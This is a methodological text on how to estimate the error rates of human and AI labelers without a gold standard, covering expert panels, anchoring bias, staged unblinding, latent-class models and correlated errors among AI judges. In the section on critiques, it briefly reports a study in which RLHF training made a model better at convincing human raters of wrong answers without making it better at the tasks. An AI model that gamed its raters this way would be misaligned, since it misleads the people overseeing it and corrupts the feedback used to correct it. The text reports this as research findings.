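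One of the three experts thought that the members had not contributed equally to the discussion. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* also warns that "strong personalities" can have a large influence on a consensus. A developer can check for this by comparing the panel's decisions with the opinions its members wrote down first. If the panel ends up with the senior member's first answer in nearly every dispute, the developer is paying a whole panel for one person's judgment.

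### Forcing a yes or no

A panel that must answer yes or no can be a misleading standard even if it reasons perfectly. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, simulated panels that combine several imperfect tests. In their main scenario, 20 percent of patients have the disease, and the panel sees four tests that each have 70 percent sensitivity and specificity. The panel classifies a patient as ill if the probability of disease is above 50 percent.

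If the tests' errors are independent, a patient with three positive tests out of four has a 58 percent chance of being ill, while one with two has a 20 percent chance. The panel therefore calls everyone with three or four positive tests ill, and it is right about only 66 percent of them. If researchers use its verdicts to evaluate a new test with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, whose errors are also independent, the new test will appear to have 63 percent sensitivity and 83 percent specificity. It looks worse than it is because the verdicts leave out the panel's remaining uncertainty, even though each one is the best possible decision for that patient.

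*Forcing dichotomous disease classification from reference standards leads to bias* (2019), the later and fuller account of the simulation, adds that the size and direction of the bias depend on prevalence, the number and accuracy of the panel's tests, and the accuracy of the new test. Developers have no standard correction that they could apply to every panel.

Jenniskens and colleagues suggest that experts give probabilities instead. Suppose a panel rates some answers as 80 percent likely to contain a false claim and others as 20 percent likely. An AI labeler flags 74 percent of the first group and 26 percent of the second. If the panel's probabilities are accurate and the AI labeler's errors are independent of the panel's evidence, then:

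0.8 × sensitivity + 0.2 × false-positive rate = 0.74

0.2 × sensitivity + 0.8 × false-positive rate = 0.26

The solution is a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent. Counting an answer rated 80 percent as four fifths of a positive isn't enough. In the simulated scenario above, this would put the new test's sensitivity at about 50 percent, which is further off than the estimate from yes-or-no verdicts.

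Experts' probabilities may not be accurate, though. If each of Handels and colleagues' experts had been right 85 percent of the time, as their confidence implied, and their errors had been independent, all three would have agreed at least 61 percent of the time before the meeting. They agreed 52 percent of the time, so they may have been overconfident, but 11 cases are far too few to establish that. It takes less work to grade confidence by the pattern of votes, as *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* does with three independent diagnoses of each patient with suspected sepsis.

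Excluding doubtful items limits which cases the results apply to. Baek and colleagues excluded 131 images because the senior ophthalmologist could not decide whether they showed macular degeneration. That is only 2 percent of the images, but it equals 14 percent of the number of positives. The reported sensitivities apply only to images that an expert could classify, while a screening service would also have to handle the rest.

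### When the panel sees the AI's label

Incorporation bias is most direct when the AI labeler's own output counts toward the standard used to judge it. In *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) criticize a study of the same name by Ndiaye and colleagues for this bias. The study compared commercial AI software with 11 radiologists on X-rays of 50 dogs and cats. It defined the correct answer for each finding as the median of the AI's reading and those of the radiologists who had read the case, who numbered fewer than six on average.

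Joslyn and colleagues are right that it is circular to score the AI against labels it voted on, but the radiologists also voted on the labels they were scored against. The circularity should therefore have inflated everyone's accuracy more than it distorted the comparison between the AI and the radiologists. The AI's vote could change a label only when the radiologists were closely split, so the study's claim that the AI beat the median radiologist on highly ambiguous cases deserves the most suspicion.

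Incorporation bias can also favor people. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.60. An arbitration process turned their grades into final grades, with which the first grader agreed at 0.66 and the second at 0.84. The algorithm agreed with the same final grades at 0.47. That is lower than all three human figures, but 0.60 is a fairer benchmark for the algorithm than 0.84.

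An AI labeler with no vote still influences the panel if adjudicators can see its label. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a bias psychologists call *anchoring*. Suppose an adjudicator working alone is right on 90 percent of disputes, and the AI labeler is right on half. If the adjudicator sees the AI's label and accepts it without thinking 20 percent of the time, the accuracy of the rulings falls to 82 percent. The rulings also favor the AI in 60 percent of disputes, although it is right in only half.

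The same habit can be harmless for the training data. If the AI labeler were right on 95 percent of disputes, accepting its label 20 percent of the time would raise the accuracy of the rulings from 90 to 91 percent. But the share of rulings in the AI's favor would also rise, from 86 to 89 percent, only because the adjudicator had seen its label. A developer can reasonably show the AI's label to people correcting a dataset, but should hide it from people measuring the AI's accuracy.

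Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, show how much an AI's output can change people's judgments. Seven radiologists looked for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with brittle bones. At least eight weeks later, they reread the images with the output of a commercial AI tool. Two other senior radiologists, who also had the children's clinical details and any earlier scans, had set the reference.

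| Unit | Agreement among readers (kappa), without → with AI | Readers' accuracy, without → with AI | Readers' sensitivity, without → with AI | Accuracy of the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | 0.52 → 0.74 | 83.4% → 90.7% | 87.9% → 91.9% | 74.8% |
| Image | 0.57 → 0.78 | 84.6% → 91.6% | 86.4% → 90.2% | 82.1% |
| Single fracture | 0.53 → 0.66 | 76.3% → 80.0% | 79.9% → 77.1% | 65.2% |

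Accuracy rose along with agreement, even though the AI was less accurate than the radiologists. The rise in agreement alone could not have shown that accuracy had improved. If all seven radiologists had copied the AI's verdicts, they would have agreed perfectly, but their accuracy per examination would have fallen to 74.8 percent.

The results for single fractures are less encouraging. When the radiologists could see the AI's output, they marked far fewer false fractures but also found slightly fewer real ones. The average reader withdrew 25 correct findings and added 19 correct ones. The AI had missed 80 of the 206 fractures, and about 16 of the 25 withdrawn findings were among those it missed, which suggests that the absence of a flag can influence readers as well as its presence.

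It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the AI. When radiologists changed their verdict on an examination, the new verdict was right 72 percent of the time if it matched the AI and 70 percent if it contradicted it, which suggests that a second reading helped in itself. For single images, however, the figures were 83 and 47 percent. Pauling and colleagues had no control group that read the images twice without AI, and they suggest adding one in future studies.

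### Critiques that help and answers that persuade

Untrained people often can't judge the answers of current models, even with plenty of time. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) measured how much expertise matters using *GPQA*, a benchmark of graduate-level, four-option science questions. Experts in a question's field got 65 percent right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average and had full access to the web. Polling more non-experts would not reliably close such a gap, so developers need specialists for feedback on such questions.

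*GPQA* used a simple form of staged unblinding with its experts. They answered first, then saw the question writer's answer and explanation and commented on them. Their accuracy rises to 74 percent after discounting the clear mistakes they recognized at that stage. Either the explanations corrected them, or some of the explanations led them to abandon a defensible answer. Because the first answers are on record, a later reviewer can examine the questions where experts changed their minds.

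An AI model can provide this kind of explanation for far more items than a human expert can. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to critique computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also found hundreds of errors in training data that human labelers had rated flawless. It sometimes described bugs that did not exist, but people working with the model reported fewer of these than the model alone and caught about as many real bugs.

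In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues gave people an AI assistant to help them check the factual accuracy of AI outputs. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, confidence and explanation. When it showed only search results and evidence, they were better at judging when to trust it.

Training a model on human approval can also make its mistakes harder to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer from a model before and after this training. The training made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems.

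That result is now in some doubt. A review of the study's code, published on the forum LessWrong in 2025, reported bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When the reviewers fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. They did not dispute the underlying incentive. If a wrong answer that convinces the rater earns the same reward as a right one, training will reinforce both. How strong the effect is in ordinary training remains uncertain.

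A critic that looks for flaws makes people reject more sound answers, while a persuasive answer makes them accept more bad ones. A panel can partly offset both effects by hearing the case for each label. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who could read a long text argued about it before judges who could not. The judges were right 74 percent of the time when a single advocate argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and 84 percent of the time when two advocates argued for opposite answers. The advocates were human, so the gap might differ with AI advocates.

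The panel can judge an argument by whether it can be checked without trusting whoever wrote it. "The function fails on an empty list" takes seconds to verify. An adjudicator who can't verify "This is the standard approach in the field" would have to take the writer's word for it, and should give the claim little weight.

### Staged unblinding for label conflicts

These findings suggest a procedure for disputes between a human and an AI labeler:

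1. The developer collects the disputed items, adds a random sample of agreements, and removes every sign of which labeler chose which label.
2. Each panel member judges each item alone, with the source material but without either label. The member records a verdict, a probability and a short reason, and can't change them later.
3. Each member then sees the strongest case for each label, in random order and in the same style and length, and records a second verdict.
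4. The members see one another's verdicts and reasons, discuss the items on which they still differ, and record a final verdict. "Undecided" is an allowed answer.
5. The developer keeps all three sets of verdicts.

The panel's first verdicts are the right ones for measuring either labeler's accuracy, because neither labeler has influenced them. The final verdicts are usually better training labels, provided that the arguments help the panel more than they mislead it.

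The developer can test that condition by mixing in items with known answers. Suppose the AI's label is right on 50 of these items and wrong on another 50. The developer shows the panel only the AI's case for each item, to isolate its effect. Before seeing it, the panel is right on 35 of the 50 items in each group. Afterward, it is right on 46 of the items where the AI is right, but on only 27 of those where the AI is wrong. Overall accuracy rises from 70 to 73 percent, but the panel now sides with the AI on 69 percent of the items, although the AI is right on only half of them.

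With these figures, showing the panel the AI's case improves the labels if the AI is right in more than 42 percent of real disputes. In the earlier example of false claims, the AI labeler was right in 73 percent of the disputes in which only the human had flagged an answer, and in 23 percent of those in which only the AI had. If the panel responds the same way to both kinds, seeing the AI's case would raise its accuracy to about 82 percent on the first kind and lower it to about 63 percent on the second. The developer could then show the AI's case only where it helps, or add the opposing case and repeat the test.

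Some members should judge the items twice without seeing any arguments, so that the developer can separate the effect of the arguments from that of a second look. The fracture study did not allow this separation. A member's first verdict can also influence the second. Handels and colleagues' experts gave their second diagnosis after seeing two more years of evidence, and they rated the influence of their first diagnosis on it at 5.7 out of 10. The change between stages may therefore understate how much the same arguments would sway someone who had not yet chosen an answer. The developer could measure the difference with a second panel that sees the arguments from the start.

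The full procedure takes a lot of expert time. In the dementia study, each expert spent about 6 minutes reviewing a case alone, and the group spent almost 9 minutes discussing each disputed case. For a panel of three, that is about 44 minutes of expert time per disputed case. At that rate, the 650 disputed pairs in the earlier example would take about 480 hours. Many developers could use the full procedure only on a random sample of disputes, and would have to settle the rest with a faster rule tested on that sample.

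## Latent-class analysis: estimating every labeler's error rate at once

Latent-class analysis needs no expert time. It treats the true label of each item as an unobserved, or *latent*, class and estimates the error rates that best explain how often the labelers agreed and disagreed. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each label is to be right. The method relies on assumptions, chiefly conditional independence, that often can't be tested from the labels alone.

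### Three agreement rates give three accuracies

Suppose three labelers compare the same pairs of answers. Their errors are independent, and each labeler is equally accurate whichever answer comes first. Write each accuracy as (1 + s) / 2, so that s is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect labeler. In these terms, the earlier formula for agreement becomes:

agreement = (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂) / 4 + (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) / 4 = (1 + s₁s₂) / 2

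Twice the agreement rate, minus one, therefore equals the product of the two s values. Take the earlier 2,000 pairs, labeled by a human and an AI labeler (now AI 1), and add a second AI labeler (AI 2). The developer knows only how often they agree:

- The human and AI 1 agree on 67.5 percent of pairs, so s_H × s₁ = 0.35.
- The human and AI 2 agree on 65 percent, so s_H × s₂ = 0.30.
- AI 1 and AI 2 agree on 71 percent, so s₁ × s₂ = 0.42.

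Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives s_H² = 0.25, so s_H is 0.5 and the human is right on 75 percent of pairs. Then s₁ = 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7 and s₂ = 0.30 / 0.5 = 0.6, which correspond to accuracies of 85 and 80 percent. The method works without known correct answers because independent labelers can agree more often than chance only if their labels track the truth, so a labeler that agrees less with the other two must be less accurate. If the AI labelers also share errors, the calculation counts the resulting agreement as accuracy.

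Two labelers are not enough to estimate each one's error rate, because many combinations of accuracies produce the same agreement rate. The 67.5 percent agreement would also fit a perfect AI labeler and a human who is right on 67.5 percent of pairs. Labeling more pairs would measure the agreement rate more precisely but would not show which combination is correct.

Even with three labelers, a second solution fits the agreement rates. If every s changes sign, the products stay the same, so accuracies of 25, 15 and 20 percent would produce identical data. Statisticians call this ambiguity *label switching*. The analysis splits the items into two classes, but the data don't determine which class is which. The developer has to use outside knowledge to rule out one solution, for example by assuming that the human is right more than half the time.

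The estimates are also less precise than they look. Each accuracy has a 95 percent margin of error of just under 3 points with 2,000 pairs, and 8 to 9 points with 200. Occasionally an estimate is impossible, which means that the sample is too small or an assumption is false. For example, agreement rates of 80, 80 and 65 percent would imply that one labeler is right 105 percent of the time.

### A probability for each item

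Once the accuracies are known, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a particular label is right. Suppose the human prefers the first answer and both AI labelers prefer the second. If the second is better, the two AI labelers are right and the human is wrong, which has probability 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.17. If the first is better, the probability of the same three labels is 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.0225. With the order of the answers shuffled, both cases are equally likely beforehand, so:

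P(second answer is better) = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.0225) = 88 percent

The same calculation covers every pattern of votes in the 2,000 pairs.

| Votes | Pairs | Chance that the majority is right | Expected wrong majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1,035 | 98.6% | 15 |
| Human against both AI labelers | 385 | 88.3% | 45 |
| AI 2 against the human and AI 1 | 315 | 81.0% | 60 |
| AI 1 against the human and AI 2 | 265 | 67.9% | 85 |

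A majority vote would choose the same labels here, but it would treat every 2–1 split alike. The probabilities show which pairs are most useful for an expert to review. If a perfect expert reviewed only the 265 pairs on which AI 1 disagrees with the other two labelers, the share of wrong labels would fall from 10.3 to 6 percent. Fifteen errors are also expected among the unanimous pairs, which discrepant analysis assumes are all labeled correctly.

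When labelers differ more in accuracy, the model can favor the minority's label. In the earlier example of one AI labeler at 95 percent and two people at 75 percent, the AI's accuracy gives odds of 19 to 1 for its label, and the two people's accuracy gives odds of 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, against it. The combined odds are 19 to 9, so the AI's label is right with probability 19/28, or 68 percent, even though it is outvoted.

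### The general model

Yes-or-no labels need more parameters, because each labeler has a separate sensitivity and specificity, and the prevalence π is unknown too. The probability that labelers 1 and 2 flag an answer and labeler 3 passes it is:

π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

Every other pattern has a similar formula. The *likelihood* of the data is the product of these probabilities, each raised to the power of the number of items that showed the pattern. Fitting the model means finding the error rates and prevalence that maximize the likelihood.

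Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the amount of information in the data. R labelers have 2R error rates, and the prevalence adds one more unknown. The labelers can produce 2ᴿ patterns of labels, but the pattern counts must add up to the number of items, so only 2ᴿ − 1 counts are free to vary.

| Labelers | Unknowns | Free counts |
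|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

The model needs at least three labelers, but with only three it usually fits the data exactly whether or not its assumptions are true. Adding a fourth leaves six degrees of freedom for testing the fit.

In Walter and Irwig's main example, three radiologists independently read the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lung. All three saw thickening in 34 men, and none did in 1,513. The model estimates that 5.4 percent of the men had thickening, and that the first and third radiologists each missed about a quarter of these cases, while the second missed 36 percent. The second also raised more than three times as many false alarms. Measured against the majority opinion instead, the three appear to have missed only 15, 25 and 16 percent.

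The estimated error rates imply a 27 percent chance that thickening was present if only the first radiologist saw it, but a 6 percent chance if only the second did. A vote count would treat these cases the same. The rates also imply that about two men had thickening that all three radiologists missed, which a vote count would not reveal.

The study is large, but its sensitivity estimates are still imprecise. The first radiologist's 76 percent has a margin of error of about 22 points. Only about 91 of the men had thickening, so the margin would have been almost 9 points even if the researchers had known exactly which ones, and not knowing more than doubled it.

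### Two labelers and two populations

A developer with only one human and one AI labeler can sometimes estimate both labelers' error rates without a third by using two kinds of items. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proved that two tests are enough if researchers give both to two populations with different prevalences. Each population supplies three free counts, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two prevalences.

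Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district and in a sanatorium.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

Few people in the school district had the disease, so nearly all the disagreements there were false positives. In the sanatorium, where the disease was common, false negatives were much more frequent. Comparing the two groups makes it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Hui and Walter estimated that Mantoux missed 3.4 percent of cases and Tine 3.1 percent, with false-positive rates of 0.7 and 1.6 percent. They estimated prevalence at 2.7 percent in the schools and 71.7 percent in the sanatorium. An earlier study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis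 found similar miss rates, 3.0 percent for Mantoux and 3.3 percent for Tine.

Label switching also occurs here. The counts would fit equally well if 97 percent of the schoolchildren were ill and the Mantoux test was positive in 97 percent of healthy people and almost no ill people. Hui and Walter rule this out by requiring the standard test to have some practical value.

The method needs prevalences that are far apart. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn that it can perform very poorly when they are similar. It can also need a lot of data. For a planned trial of a cattle tuberculosis test, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* found that estimating a sensitivity of 70 percent to within about 5 percentage points would take 50,000 samples.

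Each labeler must also have the same error rates in both populations, which is a harder condition for AI labels to meet. Suppose a developer uses ordinary traffic, where 10 percent of answers contain a false claim, and adversarial prompts, where half do. The human catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound answers in both sets. The AI labeler wrongly flags 5 percent of sound answers in both, but catches 60 percent of false claims in ordinary traffic and only 40 percent in the adversarial set, where they are subtler.

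With unlimited data, Hui and Walter's solution would give an estimate of 37.5 percent for the AI labeler's sensitivity, lower than its true value in either set, and 17 percent for the prevalence in ordinary traffic instead of 10. The fit would be perfect, because six unknowns can match six counts exactly, so the developer could not detect the errors from the data. Fiedler's biology results showed that this danger is real. Adding a third labeler is usually safer than adding a second population.

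### Dawid and Skene's algorithm

Large labeling projects have many labelers, several possible labels and gaps where someone skipped an item. Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced the standard tool for such data in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They wanted to measure errors in patient records, and in one of their datasets, five anesthetists rated the same patients' fitness for surgery. Their method gives each labeler an *error matrix*, which lists the probability that the labeler gives each label, for each possible true label. For yes-or-no labels, the matrix contains just the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements.

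If the true labels were known, estimating the matrices would only take counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable true labels. The algorithm, called *expectation–maximization* (EM), alternates between the two:

1. Start with a rough guess at each item's true label, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate the prevalence of each label and every labeler's error matrix.
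3. Use these to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for each item.
4. Recalculate the prevalences and matrices, counting an item that is 88 percent likely to be positive as 0.88 of a positive and 0.12 of a negative.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates stop changing.

In the example with 2,000 pairs, where each labeler has a single accuracy, the estimates develop like this:

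| | Human | AI 1 | AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the majority vote | 80.8% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| After one round | 76.9% | 84.8% | 81.4% |
| After two rounds | 75.8% | 84.5% | 80.7% |
| After three rounds | 75.4% | 84.5% | 80.4% |
| Final | 75% | 85% | 80% |

The values in the first row are too high for every labeler because each labeler's own vote helped set the majority. Each later round reduces the weight of uncertain majorities. Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure." It never makes the fit worse, but it can stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall, so running it from several starting points is wise.

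EM can also produce implausible error rates when data are scarce. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) note in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that it often returns probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original results. If an annotator happens to make no visible mistakes on ten items of one kind, the model then treats that annotator as infallible on such items and never overrules their labels.

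### Adding prior knowledge

Bayesian versions avoid this by combining the labels with a *prior*, a statement of which error rates were plausible before anyone saw the data. They produce a range of probable values for every error rate and every item's true label, instead of a single best guess. Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal published such a method for diagnostic tests in 1995.

By default, Pullin and colleagues' software uses a mild prior, which acts as if each labeler had already labeled eight extra items for each true label and got 60 percent of them right. If the true labels were known, a labeler who was right on ten out of ten items with a given true label would get an estimated accuracy of 14.8 / 18, or 82 percent. With a thousand out of a thousand, the estimate would be 99.7 percent, so the prior matters only when there is little evidence. A *hierarchical* version of the model estimates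 the typical error rates of the whole group and pulls each labeler's estimates toward them. This suits crowdsourced labels, where many people each label only a few items.

A prior can also replace missing information, so researchers can fit models that would otherwise have too few labelers. Lewis and Torgerson insist that researchers justify such priors with evidence, because the results may depend heavily on them. Suppose a developer has only the human and AI 1, who agree on 67.5 percent of pairs. An audit of 100 similar pairs, done before the developer used AI labels, found the human right on 75. That puts the human's accuracy between about 66 and 84 percent, so AI 1's could be from 76 to 100 percent. An audit of 1,000 pairs would narrow AI 1's range to 82 to 89 percent, but more labels from the same two labelers would not narrow it.

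### Tuberculosis without a gold standard

The tuberculosis study by MacLean and colleagues shows what a carefully built Bayesian model can add to a composite reference. Each patient had four test results: culture, microscopy, the DNA test Xpert, and a less specific test that detects the body's reaction rather than the bacterium. Other diseases can cause the same reaction, so the model has four latent classes instead of two, one for each combination of tuberculosis (present or absent) and reaction (present or absent). The model also lets the amount of bacteria in a sample affect several tests at once, because a sample with few bacteria is likely to be negative on all of them.

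For the 230 patients with suspected meningitis, the model estimated every test's accuracy, while the composite had produced figures only for Xpert.

| Test | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | 61% (43–83%) | 99% |
| Xpert | 53% (36–73%) | 99.5% |
| Microscopy | 28% (15–43%) | 99% |
| Enzyme level | 83% (65–95%) | 91% |

The model can also be used to evaluate the composites. Counting a patient as ill after any one positive test has an estimated sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 88 percent. Requiring two positive tests raises the specificity to 99 percent but lowers the sensitivity to 64 percent. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the model, which served as the reference.

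The intervals are wide because, by the model's estimate, only about 37 of the patients had the disease. Still, one estimate with a wide interval is more useful than the four conflicting figures the composites gave for Xpert, with no indication of which was right.

MacLean and colleagues found no good way to check the model against outside evidence. They had hoped to see doctors treat patients more often when the model gave a high probability of disease, but doctors treated almost everyone with a positive result. Among patients with suspected disease around the lungs, four tested positive only on Xpert. The model gave them a 1.6 percent chance of tuberculosis, and doctors treated all four. The model reproduced the observed counts well, and in all three forms of the disease it ranked culture above Xpert and Xpert above microscopy, as expected from the biology of the tests. These results are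 reassuring, but a wrong model could also produce them.

The choice of classes mattered too. When the researchers fitted an ordinary two-class model to the lung patients, its "ill" class seemed to include everyone with either tuberculosis or a raised enzyme level. A latent class is whatever best explains the pattern of results, which may not be what researchers meant to measure.

### Asking one AI labeler ten times

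A latent-class model needs at least three labels per item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025, revised 2026) tested whether repeated judgments from one AI labeler, which vary because language models choose their words partly at random, can stand in for labels from separate labelers. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model judged every item ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgments. The researchers then compared the results with human labels that the latent-class model had not used.

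Repeated judgments by the same model added little information. If ρ is the correlation between two judgments of the same item by the same model, N judgments contain as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. On the 150 items that were evenly split between right and wrong answers, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For Qwen3-32B under the standard prompt, ρ was 0.72, so ten judgments were equivalent to 1.34 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.39.

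The standard model assumes independence, so it treats this consistency as accuracy and cannot distinguish an AI labeler that gives the same wrong verdict ten times from one that gives the right verdict ten times. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set, the 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The estimated sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates was too low in all 42, typically by 31 percentage points.

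Zhang and Martinez address this by letting the chance of a positive verdict vary from item to item, even among items with the same true label. Their *beta-binomial* model needs one extra parameter, the correlation ρ, and generally at least five judgments per item. On the evenly split items, its intervals for the false-positive rate contained the human-based value in 90 percent of cases, but they were about twelve times as wide, averaging 53 percentage points. Intervals this wide mainly show how little one labeler's repeated judgments can establish. In simulations with ρ at 0.9, even the corrected model underestimated the total error by 19 points.

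The model's accuracy depended on Youden's J, which is the labeler's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. When J was above 0.8, the estimated share of right answers was off by less than 3 percentage points on average, but when J was below 0.2, it was off by an average of 34. In seven combinations J was zero or negative, and the model ranked wrong answers above right ones. This is label switching again, and it happens because the model assumes J is positive.

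A few known labels help with some of this. When Zhang and Martinez revealed the true labels of 10 percent of the items, the average error in the estimated share of right answers fell from 12 to 3 points in the combinations where J was positive. They chose those items to have nearly the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set, so a random sample would help less. The known labels did not help the model classify the remaining items better, because they add no information about any individual item.

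### Using human votes as an anchor

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) used a different Bayesian model, which gives people a special role, to evaluate automated judges ranging from simple word-matching formulas to GPT-5.4-mini. Four small language models answered 100 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, plus 100 ambiguous and 100 unambiguous questions from AmbigQA. One person marked every answer as correct or incorrect. A second person marked one model's answers to the TriviaQA questions and the ambiguous questions, and the two people agreed at a kappa of 0.88 on the former and 0.75 on the latter.

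In Dawid and Skene's model, a human is one more labeler with unknown error rates. Ilia and Aziz instead use the human votes to set each answer's prior probability of being correct, before considering any automated judge. This probability averages 75 percent if one person marked the answer correct, 83 percent if two people did, and 50 percent if two people split. Their model then estimates each automated judge's sensitivity and specificity while allowing for this uncertainty.

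This prevents label switching, because the human votes fix which class means "correct," and it works with a single human label per item. But the 75 percent comes from the prior, not the data, so a careful expert and a careless annotator start with the same weight. The approach makes sense when people are clearly the better judges, as they probably are when checking short trivia answers against a list of accepted ones. It is less suitable for testing whether an AI labeler has become more accurate than the human labelers.

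A developer with an audit sample can anchor the latent-class model without favoring the human or the AI. In Dawid and Skene's algorithm, the developer holds the audited items' true labels fixed in every round and estimates every labeler's error rates, including the human's, from all the items together.

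## Errors that labelers share

When two AI labelers have the same bias, a latent-class model that assumes independent errors overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of a human who makes different mistakes.

### When agreement looks like accuracy

Take the 2,000 pairs from the previous section, with a human who is right on 75 percent, AI 1 on 85 percent and AI 2 on 80 percent. With independent errors, both AI labelers would be wrong on 3 percent of pairs. Suppose they are both wrong on 10 percent instead, perhaps because both favor confident answers, while the human's errors stay independent of theirs. Each labeler is exactly as accurate as before, but the AI labelers now agree on 85 percent of pairs instead of 71 percent. That raises s₁ × s₂ from 0.42 to 0.70. The human agrees with each of them as often as before, so the calculation becomes s_H² = 0.35 × 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.15, and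 the estimates change as follows:

| | True accuracy | Estimate that assumes independence |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 75% | 69% |
| AI 1 | 85% | 95% |
| AI 2 | 80% | 89% |

AI 1's lead over the human grows from 10 points to 26. The probabilities for single items are even further off. On the 525 pairs where the human disagrees with both AI labelers, the model gives a 98.6 percent probability that the AI labelers are right. They are right on 71 percent, so they are wrong on 150 pairs, while the model's probability implies about 8.

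The model also chooses AI 1's label when the human and AI 2 both disagree with it, so its final labels match AI 1's on every pair. It estimates that these labels are 95 percent accurate, but their true accuracy is 85 percent, slightly below the 86 percent from a simple majority vote.

### How often AI judges make the same mistakes

In this example, the correlation between the AI labelers' errors is 0.49, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail together. Studies of real judges have found similar values.

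*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the formula given earlier for repeated judgments, the nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)), and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

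More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped. The majority was right on 72 percent of items instead of the expected 94, and Dawid and Skene's algorithm did slightly worse, at 70.7 percent. No set of weights can correct an item that every judge gets wrong, and across four datasets, neither that algorithm nor weighting judges by their measured accuracy closed more than 11 percent of the gap between actual and expected accuracy.

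The reference labels in that study are the human majority's choices, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. About half of the mistakes that all nine judges made came from calling a pair of sentences a contradiction too readily, which could reflect a different understanding of "contradiction". But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs whose reference labels don't depend on a poll, they were equivalent to 2.0.

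More accurate judges seem to share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2. Each judge was right on 91 to 93 percent of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Five small open-weight judges averaged 66 percent accuracy, and their errors had an average correlation of only 0.20. Among the leading models, errors were about as correlated for judges from different providers (0.42) as for three versions of Google's Gemini (0.40).

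However, mistakes in the benchmark could account for a good part of the 0.56. Suppose the reference label is wrong on 4 percent of pairs, and each judge is independently wrong on another 4 percent. Each judge would then appear to be right on 92 percent of pairs, and the judges' apparent errors would correlate at 0.46 because good judges all contradict a wrong label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* points out that RewardBench 2 took some of its reference labels from other AI models, so wrong labels are plausible. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10 percent of the reference labels and found that the correlation barely changed, but they ran this check on open-weight judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

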